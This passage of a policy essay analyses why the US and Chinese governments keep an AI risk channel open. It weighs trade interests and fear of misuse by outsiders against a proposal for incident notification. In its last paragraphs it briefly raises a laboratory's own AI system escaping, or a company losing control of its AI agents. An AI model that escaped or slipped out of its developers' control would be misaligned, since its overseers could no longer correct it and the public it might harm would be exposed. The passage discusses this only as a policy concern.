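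Trade gives both governments a reason to keep relations calm. Beijing wants to stop further chip controls, and Washington wants rare earths and buyers for its crops. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Trump was Xi's "best option" for stopping the spiral of export controls. Talking politely about AI risk requires little of Beijing and helps preserve that relationship. If the truce broke down in January and the AI channel ended with it, the channel was probably a by-product of the trade talks. If the channel survived, the governments must value it for its own sake.

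Fear of misuse by third parties is the best rival explanation, because both governments gave it as a reason. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and Xi proposed joint efforts to prevent misuse. Sullivan also lists terrorists' use of AI among the threats the two countries share. Fearon suggested this common interest, and either government can pursue it without admitting that its own laboratories are unsafe.

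The content of the talks did change, though. In May, Bessent described rules for keeping models out of the wrong hands. By September he was proposing that each country notify the other of incidents, which would help more if a laboratory's own system escaped than against terrorists. The July attack is the most obvious event between the two proposals, although a notification channel could also help governments identify who was behind a deliberate attack.

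The channel's rules should help show which danger the governments had in mind. If they cover only attacks by outsiders, fear of misuse is enough to explain them. If they require each government to tell the other when one of its companies loses control of its own AI agents, then each will have accepted some embarrassment, and revealed something about its laboratories, to guard against a risk that its own AI development creates.
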